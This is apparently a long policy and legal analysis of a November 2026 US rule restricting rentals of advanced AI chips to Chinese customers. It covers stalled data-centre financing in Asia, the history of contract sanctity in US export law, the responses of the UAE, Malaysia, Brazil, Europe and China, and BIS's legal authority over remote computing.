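Before November 2026, American policy largely allowed operators to rent chips to Chinese companies, and lenders lent on that basis. According to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Data centre financing may hit the brakes*, data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have raised about $49 billion in loans since 2023. They often pledged their customer contracts, and sometimes the chips, as security. Many of the customers were Chinese technology companies.

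The Japanese company Datasection, which used to sell marketing software and now runs AI data centres, shows how much can depend on one customer. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Datasection signed a $406 million contract with a large cloud company in July 2025 and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s to serve that customer from a site near Osaka. The newspaper's sources identified the customer as Tencent, but Datasection has not confirmed this. If the customer pays evenly over the reported three-year term, Datasection needs about two years of payments to cover the price of the chips, before electricity and interest.

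Datasection also said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. Under the reading of the 2023 rule that BIS announced in November, a data centre whose only remote user is a Chinese company needed a licence all along. Unless the approval was itself a licence, the department now objects to an arrangement it had accepted.

Lenders reacted to the November rule within days. The table lists loans reported as delayed or in doubt in NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* and The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*.

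| Borrower | Loan | Site | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Malaysia | ByteDance | Some delayed for further checks |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Indonesia | None named | Stalled the sale of shares in the loan |
| Aolani | $480 million | Malaysia | ByteDance | Stopped work on it |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia | Alibaba | One bank declined |
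| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

These loans come to nearly $11 billion. Zankore is the operators' strongest example because its backers are the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and Nvidia. Its lenders want to know whether it can legally bring the chips into Indonesia and rent them out, and whether Washington might later withdraw a licence. Zankore has therefore stalled over a rule aimed at China, although it has no publicly named Chinese customer.

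Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote that operators and lenders would probably stay cautious even if the United States reversed the rule the next day. This supports the industry's claim that breaking existing deals discourages new ones. But some caution was overdue. Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, told Bloomberg that the pause could be healthy because the market had been so "frothy".

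Exporters also warn that buyers will turn to rival suppliers. That is less convincing for the most advanced AI chips, at least for now. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors the new restrictions would set back companies across China. He would have had little reason to say so if those companies could easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere. The exporters' warning is more plausible over five or ten years, and it was plainly true of the product that first made American exporters campaign for protected contracts.

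### Grain and the gas pipeline

On 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would not deliver 17 million tonnes of grain ordered by the Soviet Union. He let another 8 million tonnes go ahead because a 1975 agreement between the two governments covered them, but he overrode private contracts for the rest. The Agriculture Department offered to take over exporters' blocked contracts, which moved much of the loss to taxpayers. The Soviet Union bought more from Argentina and other countries, and President Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981.

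Reagan soon interfered with contracts himself. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, he suspended licences for oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union. European companies had already contracted to supply turbines and compressors for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, or by foreign companies using licensed American technology. The law at the time allowed this. The Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* explains that the President could block existing contracts and restrict exports by foreign subsidiaries even if the goods were not American.

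The allies objected partly over jurisdiction and partly over contracts. The European Community protested that the ban broke international law. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually Reagan's closest ally, said it was wrong for one powerful country to stop others from fulfilling contracts they had already signed. Her government ordered British companies not to comply. The French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and the Commerce Department responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982.

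American exporters concluded that foreign buyers would stop trusting them. They asked Congress for "contract sanctity", a rule that new export controls should not apply to contracts already signed. The Reagan administration resisted. In a July 1985 memorandum, preserved in the file Roberts (1985), *JGR/Export Administration*, the White House budget office wrote that one of the administration's main aims in the negotiations was to keep some presidential power to break contracts for foreign policy reasons. The office also acknowledged a perception that recent controls had made American companies "unreliable suppliers".

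### The 1985 compromise

The U.S. Congress' *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* (1985) gave exporters part of what they wanted. Under the new section 6(m), the President could not use foreign-policy controls to stop exports or reexports under a contract that the parties had signed before he reported to Congress that he intended to impose the controls. Existing licences had the same protection. He could override it only by certifying three things:

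- a "breach of the peace" posed a serious and direct threat to the strategic interest of the United States;
- stopping the contracts would help remedy the threat;
- the controls would last only as long as the threat did.

Congress gave farm exporters stronger protection. It barred national-security controls on agricultural goods and provided that most foreign-policy controls on them would lapse after 60 days unless Congress approved them. In December 1985 it added a provision, now *Contract sanctity and producer embargo protection* (1985) in the United States Code, stating that farm export contracts signed before a ban "should not be abrogated".

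The 1985 Act also helped owners of goods already exported. The Commerce Secretary could not normally require an individual licence under the national-security controls for a spare part that replaced, one for one, a part in a lawfully exported product. The November 2026 rule appears to have no similar exception for replacement chips.

Both sides claimed some success. In his signing statement, archived by The American Presidency Project, Reagan said that other countries would see American exporters as more reliable and that he could still act when strategic interests were at risk. His budget office thought "breach of the peace" was broad enough to let him do so. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now Chief Justice, pointed out that the limits applied only to controls under that Act, so the President could avoid them in an appropriate case by using the International Emergency Economic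 Powers Act (IEEPA).

Section 6(m) would probably not have helped today's chip companies much. It did not apply to national-security controls. BIS has formally classed its chip controls under "regional stability", a category it used to report to Congress as foreign policy, but a determined government could have reclassified them as national-security controls. The section also protected only exports and reexports. It might have let a Malaysian operator receive GPUs it had already ordered, but an operator that changes customers without moving its chips makes an in-country transfer, which section 6(m) did not mention.

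### What survives under ECRA

The old Act lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the EAR in force under IEEPA for the next 17 years, as Roberts had foreseen they could. In 2018 Congress passed ECRA, which repealed most of the Act, including section 6(m), and contains no equivalent of that section. Section 4812(c), as printed in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), requires the President to impose controls whatever the nature of the transaction, even if an export takes place "pursuant to a purchase order or other contract requirement". The same sentence lists joint ventures and marketing efforts, so Congress was probably more concerned with companies that share technology through business partnerships. Even so, the wording leaves little room to argue that an old contract exempts a shipment from a new control. ECRA also expressly authorises the Commerce Secretary to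 suspend and revoke licences.

Exporters can still appeal to ECRA's statement of policy, under which the government should use controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and should keep the system "transparent, predictable, and timely". But officials can cite the policy too, because the sentence containing that phrase also says the system should be flexible enough to meet new threats.

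A limited form of contract sanctity remains in the EAR. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 742* reproduces a list of "contract sanctity dates", from 1986 to 1991, for chemicals and equipment that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. If an exporter signed a contract before the relevant date, BIS can review the licence application case by case or under the policy that applied at the time. A similar supplement covers exports to countries that the United States accuses of supporting terrorism. The exporter still needs a licence, but can get a more favourable review because of an old contract.

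BIS could do the same for chips by reviewing orders signed before 16 November 2026 under a more lenient policy, while keeping the power to refuse a dangerous buyer. Instead, its 30-day savings clause covers only shipments already on their way, so companies that had only signed or paid get no relief.

### How contracts divide the loss

When the government does not protect a contract, the terms the parties agreed determine who pays. Chip makers and large operators rarely publish their agreements, but some standard terms are public.

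Under an export-compliance clause, a seller that cannot get a licence does not break the contract. The buyer promises not to resell the goods to restricted users or use them for restricted purposes.

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. The International Chamber of Commerce publishes a widely used model clause, last revised in 2020, that covers embargoes, sanctions and compliance with government orders. Either side may end the contract if the obstacle lasts more than 120 days, unless they agree otherwise. BIS can pause its review period, so a licence decision can take longer than that. The Malaysian data-centre company could therefore lose its place in the queue for GPUs in April and receive its licence in May.

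Under the same model clause, a party that has gained from the other's performance must pay for the benefit when the contract ends. English law has a similar rule for contracts that become illegal or impossible to perform and have no clause covering the event. The buyer can generally recover money it has paid, although a court may let the seller keep enough to cover its expenses. Singapore has a similar statute. If the Malaysian company had paid $15 million towards a $100 million order and the seller had spent $4 million on custom racks, the company might recover $11 million. If the contract made the deposit non-refundable, the company could recover nothing.

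Cloud providers usually protect themselves in their contracts with customers as well. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement lets Amazon end the service immediately to comply with the law or a government request, and excuses failures caused by government orders. Datasection can reportedly end its large contracts if American rules change. Such terms protect the operator from claims for damages, but the operator still loses the customer's payments.

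Change-of-law clauses cover new rules that make a contract illegal or more expensive. They may require the customer to pay the extra cost, require both sides to renegotiate, or let a lender demand early repayment. The cloud company PaleBlueDot AI had a $255 million loan and was buying chips for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu to use in Japan. One of its lenders told Bloomberg it was seeking legal opinions on the rule, including whether such a change could force early repayment.

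Because of loan conditions known as covenants, an action against one company can cause a crisis for another. GMI Cloud wants to borrow $300 million for chips that Tencent would use in Thailand. According to a document Bloomberg saw, one proposed term would require GMI to repay the whole loan early if the United States added Tencent to a list of restricted parties. GMI would then owe the money just as it lost the customer whose payments would have covered it. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders might require a US licence before borrowers could draw money to buy chips. He also said an operator that loses a major customer may still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest.

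newmoney's *Data centers στην Ασία* explains that a company that borrowed to buy GPUs is more exposed to these losses than one that owns the building, because its business depends on renting out expensive chips continuously. The building's owner may find another tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres ended its contract with Megaspeed in Malaysia and gave Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts of power capacity to another cloud provider. Datasection thinks chip owners can recover quickly too. It said demand was so strong that losing a customer would at worst stop its operations for "say, a week", which weakens the claim that a change of rules ruins operators. But Datasection said this before lenders became nervous, and many operators may now be looking for non-Chinese customers at the same time.

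The chip maker could also bear some of the loss. According to Reuters, Nvidia has offered some cloud companies and AI laboratories financial guarantees, support for the resale value of their chips and commitments to rent computing power. If Nvidia has guaranteed a loan and a new rule drives away the borrower's customers, Nvidia may have to pay the lender, in addition to losing future sales.

Future contracts will probably move more of the risk to customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to prohibit restricted use and resale, and to reserve the right to audit customers and to suspend or terminate their service. It advises lenders to add export-control breaches to the events that put a borrower in default.

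### Moonshot's cancelled lease

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, gave up its $150 million lease in Indonesia within days of the November announcement. It had contracted for a cluster of Nvidia B300s, according to two people with direct knowledge of the deal who spoke to The Information. Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) notes that the price was for computing capacity, not the chips, which would have stayed in Indonesia. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the deal.

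The cluster almost certainly exceeded the remote-access threshold, which 223 B300s are enough to pass. If Moonshot had rented only 223 chips for its $150 million, it would have paid more than $670,000 per chip, while Datasection agreed to buy 10,000 B300s at about $52,000 each.

The provider had not begun the service, so it could not use the 90-day transition. It would have needed a licence first, and probably another to import the chips. Moonshot could have waited for BIS to decide, but it cancelled the deal and suspended talks on others, so in this case the uncertainty over a licence had the same effect as a ban.

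The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance ($75 million), when the advance in such contracts is typically around 15 per cent ($22.5 million). It is unclear whether Moonshot had paid, or who keeps the money if it had. A provider holding $75 million could absorb much of the loss, but one that had ordered the chips and received nothing would have to find another customer quickly.

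Supporters of the rule can fairly see this as a success, because a Chinese developer lost access to chips it is not allowed to buy. Operators object that an Indonesian project lost its customer even though the contract appeared lawful when both sides signed it.

### Did the parties know the risk?

Officials can answer that everyone in this trade should have expected the rules to change. BIS had revised its chip controls repeatedly since 2022, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to control remote access. That month The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China* reported that at least nine bankers at global lenders had privately worried about such loans. One Western bank had already refused to finance a Malaysian operator because of a Chinese connection. In the months before the rule, lenders asked for large termination fees and higher advance payments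 on loans for chips that Chinese customers would use, and lenders that charge for a risk have a weak claim to protection when it materialises.

This argument is persuasive about new rules, but much less so about BIS's claim that the 2023 rule had always covered some rentals. A careful lender could plan for BIS to change its policy in 2026, but could hardly have planned for it to announce that a 2024 shipment had been illegal when its published advice suggested otherwise. Operators would have a stronger case if they asked BIS to drop its claim about the 2023 rule, rather than to exempt every contract signed before November.

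An exemption for every signed contract would also reward companies for signing quickly. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia A800s for delivery that year and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024. BIS restricted the A800 in October. If existing contracts had been exempt, Nvidia could have kept delivering billions of dollars' worth of newly restricted chips to China.

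The problem is worse because companies can often see a control coming. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported in early November 2026 that Moonshot was seeking clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe and had a "limited window" to secure them. The 1985 law would have encouraged such a company to sign quickly, because it protected any contract signed before the President reported his plans to Congress. Congress could set an earlier cut-off, such as the introduction of a bill or BIS's first warning to the industry. But many bills never become law, and companies would have to treat each one as a possible deadline.

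A narrower protection would avoid most of the rush. BIS could give favourable review only to orders for which the buyer had paid a substantial deposit several months before the announcement, and only up to the quantity in the original contract. A company could still pay early to reserve chips, but it would have to risk its money long before it knew whether a control was coming. The Malaysian company that paid in the summer would probably qualify. Moonshot's provider might qualify for its chips, but not for permission to rent them to Moonshot, because BIS wrote the rule to control that use.

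## The buyer governments' case: dependence on supply that another state can cut

Lenders can charge more for the risk that American rules will change, and operators can write it into their contracts. A government that has planned part of its economy around American chips has fewer ways to protect itself. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) points out that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. A country that wants its own advanced computing capacity therefore depends on officials in Washington for its next delivery. Since November 2026, its operators have also needed American permission to rent large amounts of that capacity to Chinese customers.

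### The Gulf agreements

BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since late 2023. Officials were to presume approval, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). But many applications moved slowly in 2024, while the Biden administration worried that technology might pass from the Gulf to China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the state-backed company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, under security commitments that both governments supported. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

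The promises grew much larger when President Trump visited the region in May 2025. The US and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

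Approvals came later and in smaller numbers.

| Date | Recipient | US decision | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for use in the UAE | Licences | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Approval to buy | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain | Approval to buy | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies | No licence needed | No stated limit |

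The 60,400 figure represents the least computing power, although it looks like the largest. Microsoft counted in A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and by TPP 60,400 A100s equal only about 5,600 of the chips in a GB300 system. G42's approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the preliminary agreement would have given it.

An approval also sets only the maximum that can arrive. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Abu Dhabi campus was much further behind. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the planned total, should begin operating that year. The US government is not responsible for all of the delay, since a campus of that size also needs buildings and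 power stations.

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals depend on security and reporting requirements that continue after delivery. Saudi Arabia remains under this arrangement. It is in Country Group D:4, so Humain needs licences for its chips, and BIS reviews the applications with a presumption of approval.

### The UAE's status since July 2026

The UAE got better terms on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved it into Country Group A:5, which contains Washington's closest export-control partners. BIS's *News and Updates* cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that BIS has to approve the recipient of AI chips by name, correcting press reports that described the chips as licence-free for the UAE.

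In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS kept the chip licence requirement for the UAE, although countries in A:5 are normally exempt. It exempted only shipments in which the receiving company and every end user are on an approved list.

The UAE licence requirement was already in force before the November rule. BIS had kept it in July, and A&O Shearman reads the November rule as applying to the UAE only to the extent that the July rule did. Holland & Knight presents the requirement as new, though it is right that a licence is necessary unless BIS has approved everyone involved. The confusion probably comes from the drafting. Until November the EAR still contained a worldwide requirement for the most powerful chips, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS enforced that requirement only for certain countries. The November rule replaced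 it with a list of places that names the UAE.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably |
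| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | Needed; presumption of approval |
| Subsidiaries of Chinese groups | Needed; generally a presumption of denial |

Approved recipients remain subject to US export controls after the chips arrive. A ministry can receive GPUs without a licence, but it needs one to pass them to an unapproved state-owned oil company, because that would be an in-country transfer to a new end user. The end-use rules also apply, so Core42 would need permission to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, as a Malaysian operator would. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The Emirati government has reaffirmed its promise to match domestic investment with investment in American data centres, which has more to do with trade than with where the chips go.

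The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep them, the companies must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that American export-control experts had never seen such language before and could not tell whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. G42 told the publication that it already had "substantial ties to the United States" and would comply with all applicable requirements.

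G42 can apply to renew the status, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. June Park, a political economist who spoke to EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company. If the status expired, G42 could keep the chips it already has. It would need licences for new ones, though the presumption of approval would still help it. But the Emirati government would have to ask Washington again, perhaps during an unrelated dispute, to let its leading AI company keep buying freely.

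Emirati companies have mostly welcomed the arrangement. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the July rule against what he called inaccurate commentary. The November restrictions may also help the Gulf. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggested that uncertainty over American policy could give the region's technology companies an edge. An approved Emirati operator can get chips more predictably than a Malaysian one.

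The Gulf's long-term strategy is to become too useful to cut off. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the region gains autonomy by becoming part of America's computing industry. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026) describes Core42's expansion in New York. Chips in New York need no export licence, but American courts and agencies can reach them more easily than chips in Abu Dhabi. No Gulf investor owns as much as 5 per cent of Anthropic, so the strategy gives the Gulf more goodwill than control.

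### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia began tightening its own rules more than a year before BIS imposed a licence requirement on it. Malaysian officials said the Trump administration had been pressing them to do so, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). In July 2025 the trade ministry began requiring a permit to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country. The ministry said Malaysia "stands firm against any attempt to circumvent export controls", as quoted in The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

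Shortly before the November rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could check one figure against the other. At full load, 2,000 H100s and their servers draw roughly 2.6 megawatts before cooling. If an operator has declared 2,000 imported chips but its site draws only enough power for 500, officials have a reason to visit, although the chips may be idle.

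None of this kept Malaysia off the American list, but its ministers have avoided a confrontation. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He also said his government had not approved the shipments under suspicion. Johari promised to ask Washington how the rule applies to operators that serve third parties. According to UA.News' *Malaysia urges data centers to comply with US AI chip rules*, he intends to pass the answers on to all 117 approved data-centre projects.

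Malaysia is also enforcing an American blacklist on its own territory. The investment authority is to tell operators to stop hosting, leasing space to or serving seven listed companies, according to HeadTopics' *US Chip Bans Threaten Malaysia Data Centre Hub Ambitions*. Malaysia accepts that two of them are Malaysian, although the US counted three. Malaysian operators that would have had little to fear from ignoring BIS must now answer to their own government.

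Malaysia's government has a lot of investment to protect. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or about 35 per cent, of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that the new curbs would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in the worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. That is modest for an economy growing at around 5 per cent, probably because much of the money invested goes on imported equipment. The losses would be concentrated in a few places, above all the state of Johor.

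Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore in place of new restrictions, HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use the country to evade them. He also disputed the impression that Singapore has large numbers of chips. In 2025 it accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were used there, because most go straight from the factory to other countries. Wong said of the rest, "We know exactly how they are deployed".

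American officials had already carried out an on-site check at one Singaporean buyer, Megaspeed, in June 2025, four months after Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation. On the day Wong spoke, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, and their governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access". These sound closer to the UAE's approved list than to an exemption for all of Singapore.

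### Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand

Brazil's objection is mainly about competition. A Brazilian cloud provider must apply for a licence and wait, while the local subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, told Exame that this could make competition unequal (*Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA*, 2026).

The exemption could also make Brazil more dependent on the United States. A ministry that cannot wait for a Brazilian provider's licence will probably rent from an American company, which Washington can order to suspend service far more easily than it can disable chips in a Brazilian-owned data centre. The exemption makes sense for BIS because American parent companies are easier to supervise, but it works against a government that worries about a foreign cut-off.

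The Brazilian government set up a task force to measure the effects of the US restrictions on chip sales. Officials told Folha de Pernambuco (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*) that they had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, but that it had not caused significant concern within the executive. They also acknowledged that control over the supply of these chips gives Washington great influence. Brazil could complain to the World Trade Organization, but the organisation's rules let members act to protect their essential security interests, a ruling would take years, and its appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

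Resistance could also hurt a buyer country, since BIS considers a country's cooperation when it reviews applications. Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports that a country that tolerates evasion risks a lower status in the American export-control system as a whole, which would affect far more than AI chips.

The first visible effects in Indonesia and Thailand were financial, as lenders held back from lending to Zankore and GMI Cloud. Neither country is as important to Washington militarily as the UAE or has as much money to invest in the United States, and both face the same case-by-case review as Brazil.

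### Europe's search for alternatives

The November licence requirement for named countries does not cover the European Union. In an August 2025 joint statement with Washington, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and work towards matching American security requirements. Europeans have worried more about losing cloud services and software than chips. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, but the report alarmed officials across Europe.

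Some governments have since replaced American software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes away from Microsoft in October 2025. In January 2026 the French government said its civil servants would switch from Teams and Zoom to Visio, a video-call service developed by the state, by 2027.

The European Commission has tried to use its own purchasing to reduce this dependence. In October 2025 it published a framework for grading providers for a €180 million cloud contract. The criteria include who owns a provider, which country's laws bind it and how far it depends on suppliers outside the EU. An American provider with servers in Frankfurt can score well on data location but badly on legal control, because the US government could order it to cut off service.

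American companies have tried to reassure these customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to store copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud that EU residents operate through a German company. A court challenge could give customers time to move, but Microsoft would still have to obey a final judgment, and Amazon still owns the German company.

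These measures do little to reduce dependence on American chips. The EU also plans AI "gigafactories", public-private data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and has set aside €20 billion to support them. They will almost certainly run mostly on American-designed chips. Europe's leading public supercomputer, JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025, already uses about 24,000 Nvidia processors. The gigafactories would reduce Europe's reliance on American clouds but increase its need for American GPUs. That may still be an improvement, because losing access to new chips does harm far more slowly than losing a cloud account.

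### China's countermeasures

China can punish companies for obeying American orders, something no other buyer government discussed here has seriously attempted. Under rules its Ministry of Commerce issued in January 2021, a Chinese company must report within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country. Chinese officials can then forbid compliance with that law. If a company complies anyway, a Chinese company that loses money because of it can sue, unless officials have granted an exemption.

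The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China passed that June, is broader. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. The government can also freeze the assets of people and companies involved in such measures, bar them from business in China and refuse them visas. The decrees that worry ASML add to these powers.

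A Malaysian operator that rents 800 H100s to a company in Shenzhen risks losing future supplies of American chips if it has no licence by 17 February 2027 and continues the service. If it ends the service, the customer could sue in China and argue that the operator was carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure. A clause allowing termination when the law changes would help in a Malaysian court, but a Chinese judge might treat the use of that clause as the offence. The threat of a Chinese lawsuit is serious for an operator with offices, money or suppliers in China, and fairly weak for one with none.

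Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, shows how a company can end up with conflicting obligations to two governments. China's market regulator approved the purchase in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying GPUs to Chinese customers on fair terms. In 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling China its best GPUs without a licence. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. It did not say how, so the blocked sales may not have been the reason, but the announcement came during trade talks with Washington and gave Chinese negotiators another threat to use.

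China also controls supplies that other countries need. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers use in magnets, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. In October it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, a scheme that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. It also planned to scrutinise materials for advanced chips more closely. China and the United States reached a truce weeks later, and China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026.

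Europe faced the same pressure over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions in September 2025, and within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, which suggests that even basic products can give a government leverage.

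### Washington's reply

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the Commerce Department said it wants "global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", with safeguards against uses that threaten national security. On this view, foreign buyers have no right to American chips, and those that accept them can avoid trouble by complying with the conditions attached.

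The reply is strongest against the UAE. Its government negotiated the framework, reaffirmed its investment promises and received a published list of approved companies with an expiry date, so G42 can plan for April 2027. G42 does have a fair complaint about the requirement to become an American company, since nobody has explained what that means or how it would make the chips safer.

Malaysian and Brazilian companies can object that they had accepted no such condition. Most of them needed no licence before November 2026, and BIS's published advice generally allowed them to rent to Chinese customers. The Malaysian government, however, had promised to align with American export controls in a trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. That agreement's future was left in doubt when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind it in February 2026.

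Washington can also point to the scale of the rental business. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, with about three-quarters of that in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. That would put roughly 18 per cent of China's computing capacity in Southeast Asia. A government that limits chip sales to China could hardly ignore that share, however cooperative Malaysia has been.

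The five countries still have no clear way off the list. National Law Review's account of the rule describes no standard that a country could meet to have the requirement lifted. Malaysia introduced permits in 2025, and a former BIS official thought at the time that they might persuade Washington to relax its restrictions. Malaysia has since added disclosure duties and taken action against blacklisted companies. BIS could reward such efforts by publishing the standard it expects countries to meet, and governments can ask it to do so before the comment period closes.

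## Does US law allow control after the sale, and who pays?

A company that loses money because of the November rule could sue instead of waiting for its government to negotiate with Washington. The case would raise the questions of whether BIS had the power to make the rule, whether a court would hear the complaint and whether anyone owes the company compensation. US law strongly favours the government on compensation and on most of what BIS does before delivery. The government's position is weaker once the chips are in a foreign data centre. No court appears to have ruled on the November rule yet.

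### A service, or a new use for a chip

The best evidence against BIS's legal authority here is its own advice. In 2008 a company asked whether grid and cloud computing fell under the EAR. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity did not, because the provider ships the user nothing, and that the provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. DeButts (2014) counts three such opinions, including one from 2011 on foreign employees of cloud providers. In the last, the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS concluded that customers who run a program on a server without downloading it have not received the program, even if they work for a foreign government that would need a licence to obtain a copy.

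If running a program remotely does not count as receiving it, the same is true of using a GPU remotely. Critics can therefore argue that § 744.24, the new section on data centres, regulates a service. Congress gave BIS little power over services. Under ECRA, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President controls "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items", whether by Americans or foreigners. An item is "a commodity, software, or technology", and an hour of computing is none of these. ECRA also lets the President control US persons' activities that involve no item, but only in connection with listed subjects such as nuclear explosives, missiles and foreign military intelligence. That power does not cover a Malaysian company that rents GPUs to a Chinese retailer.

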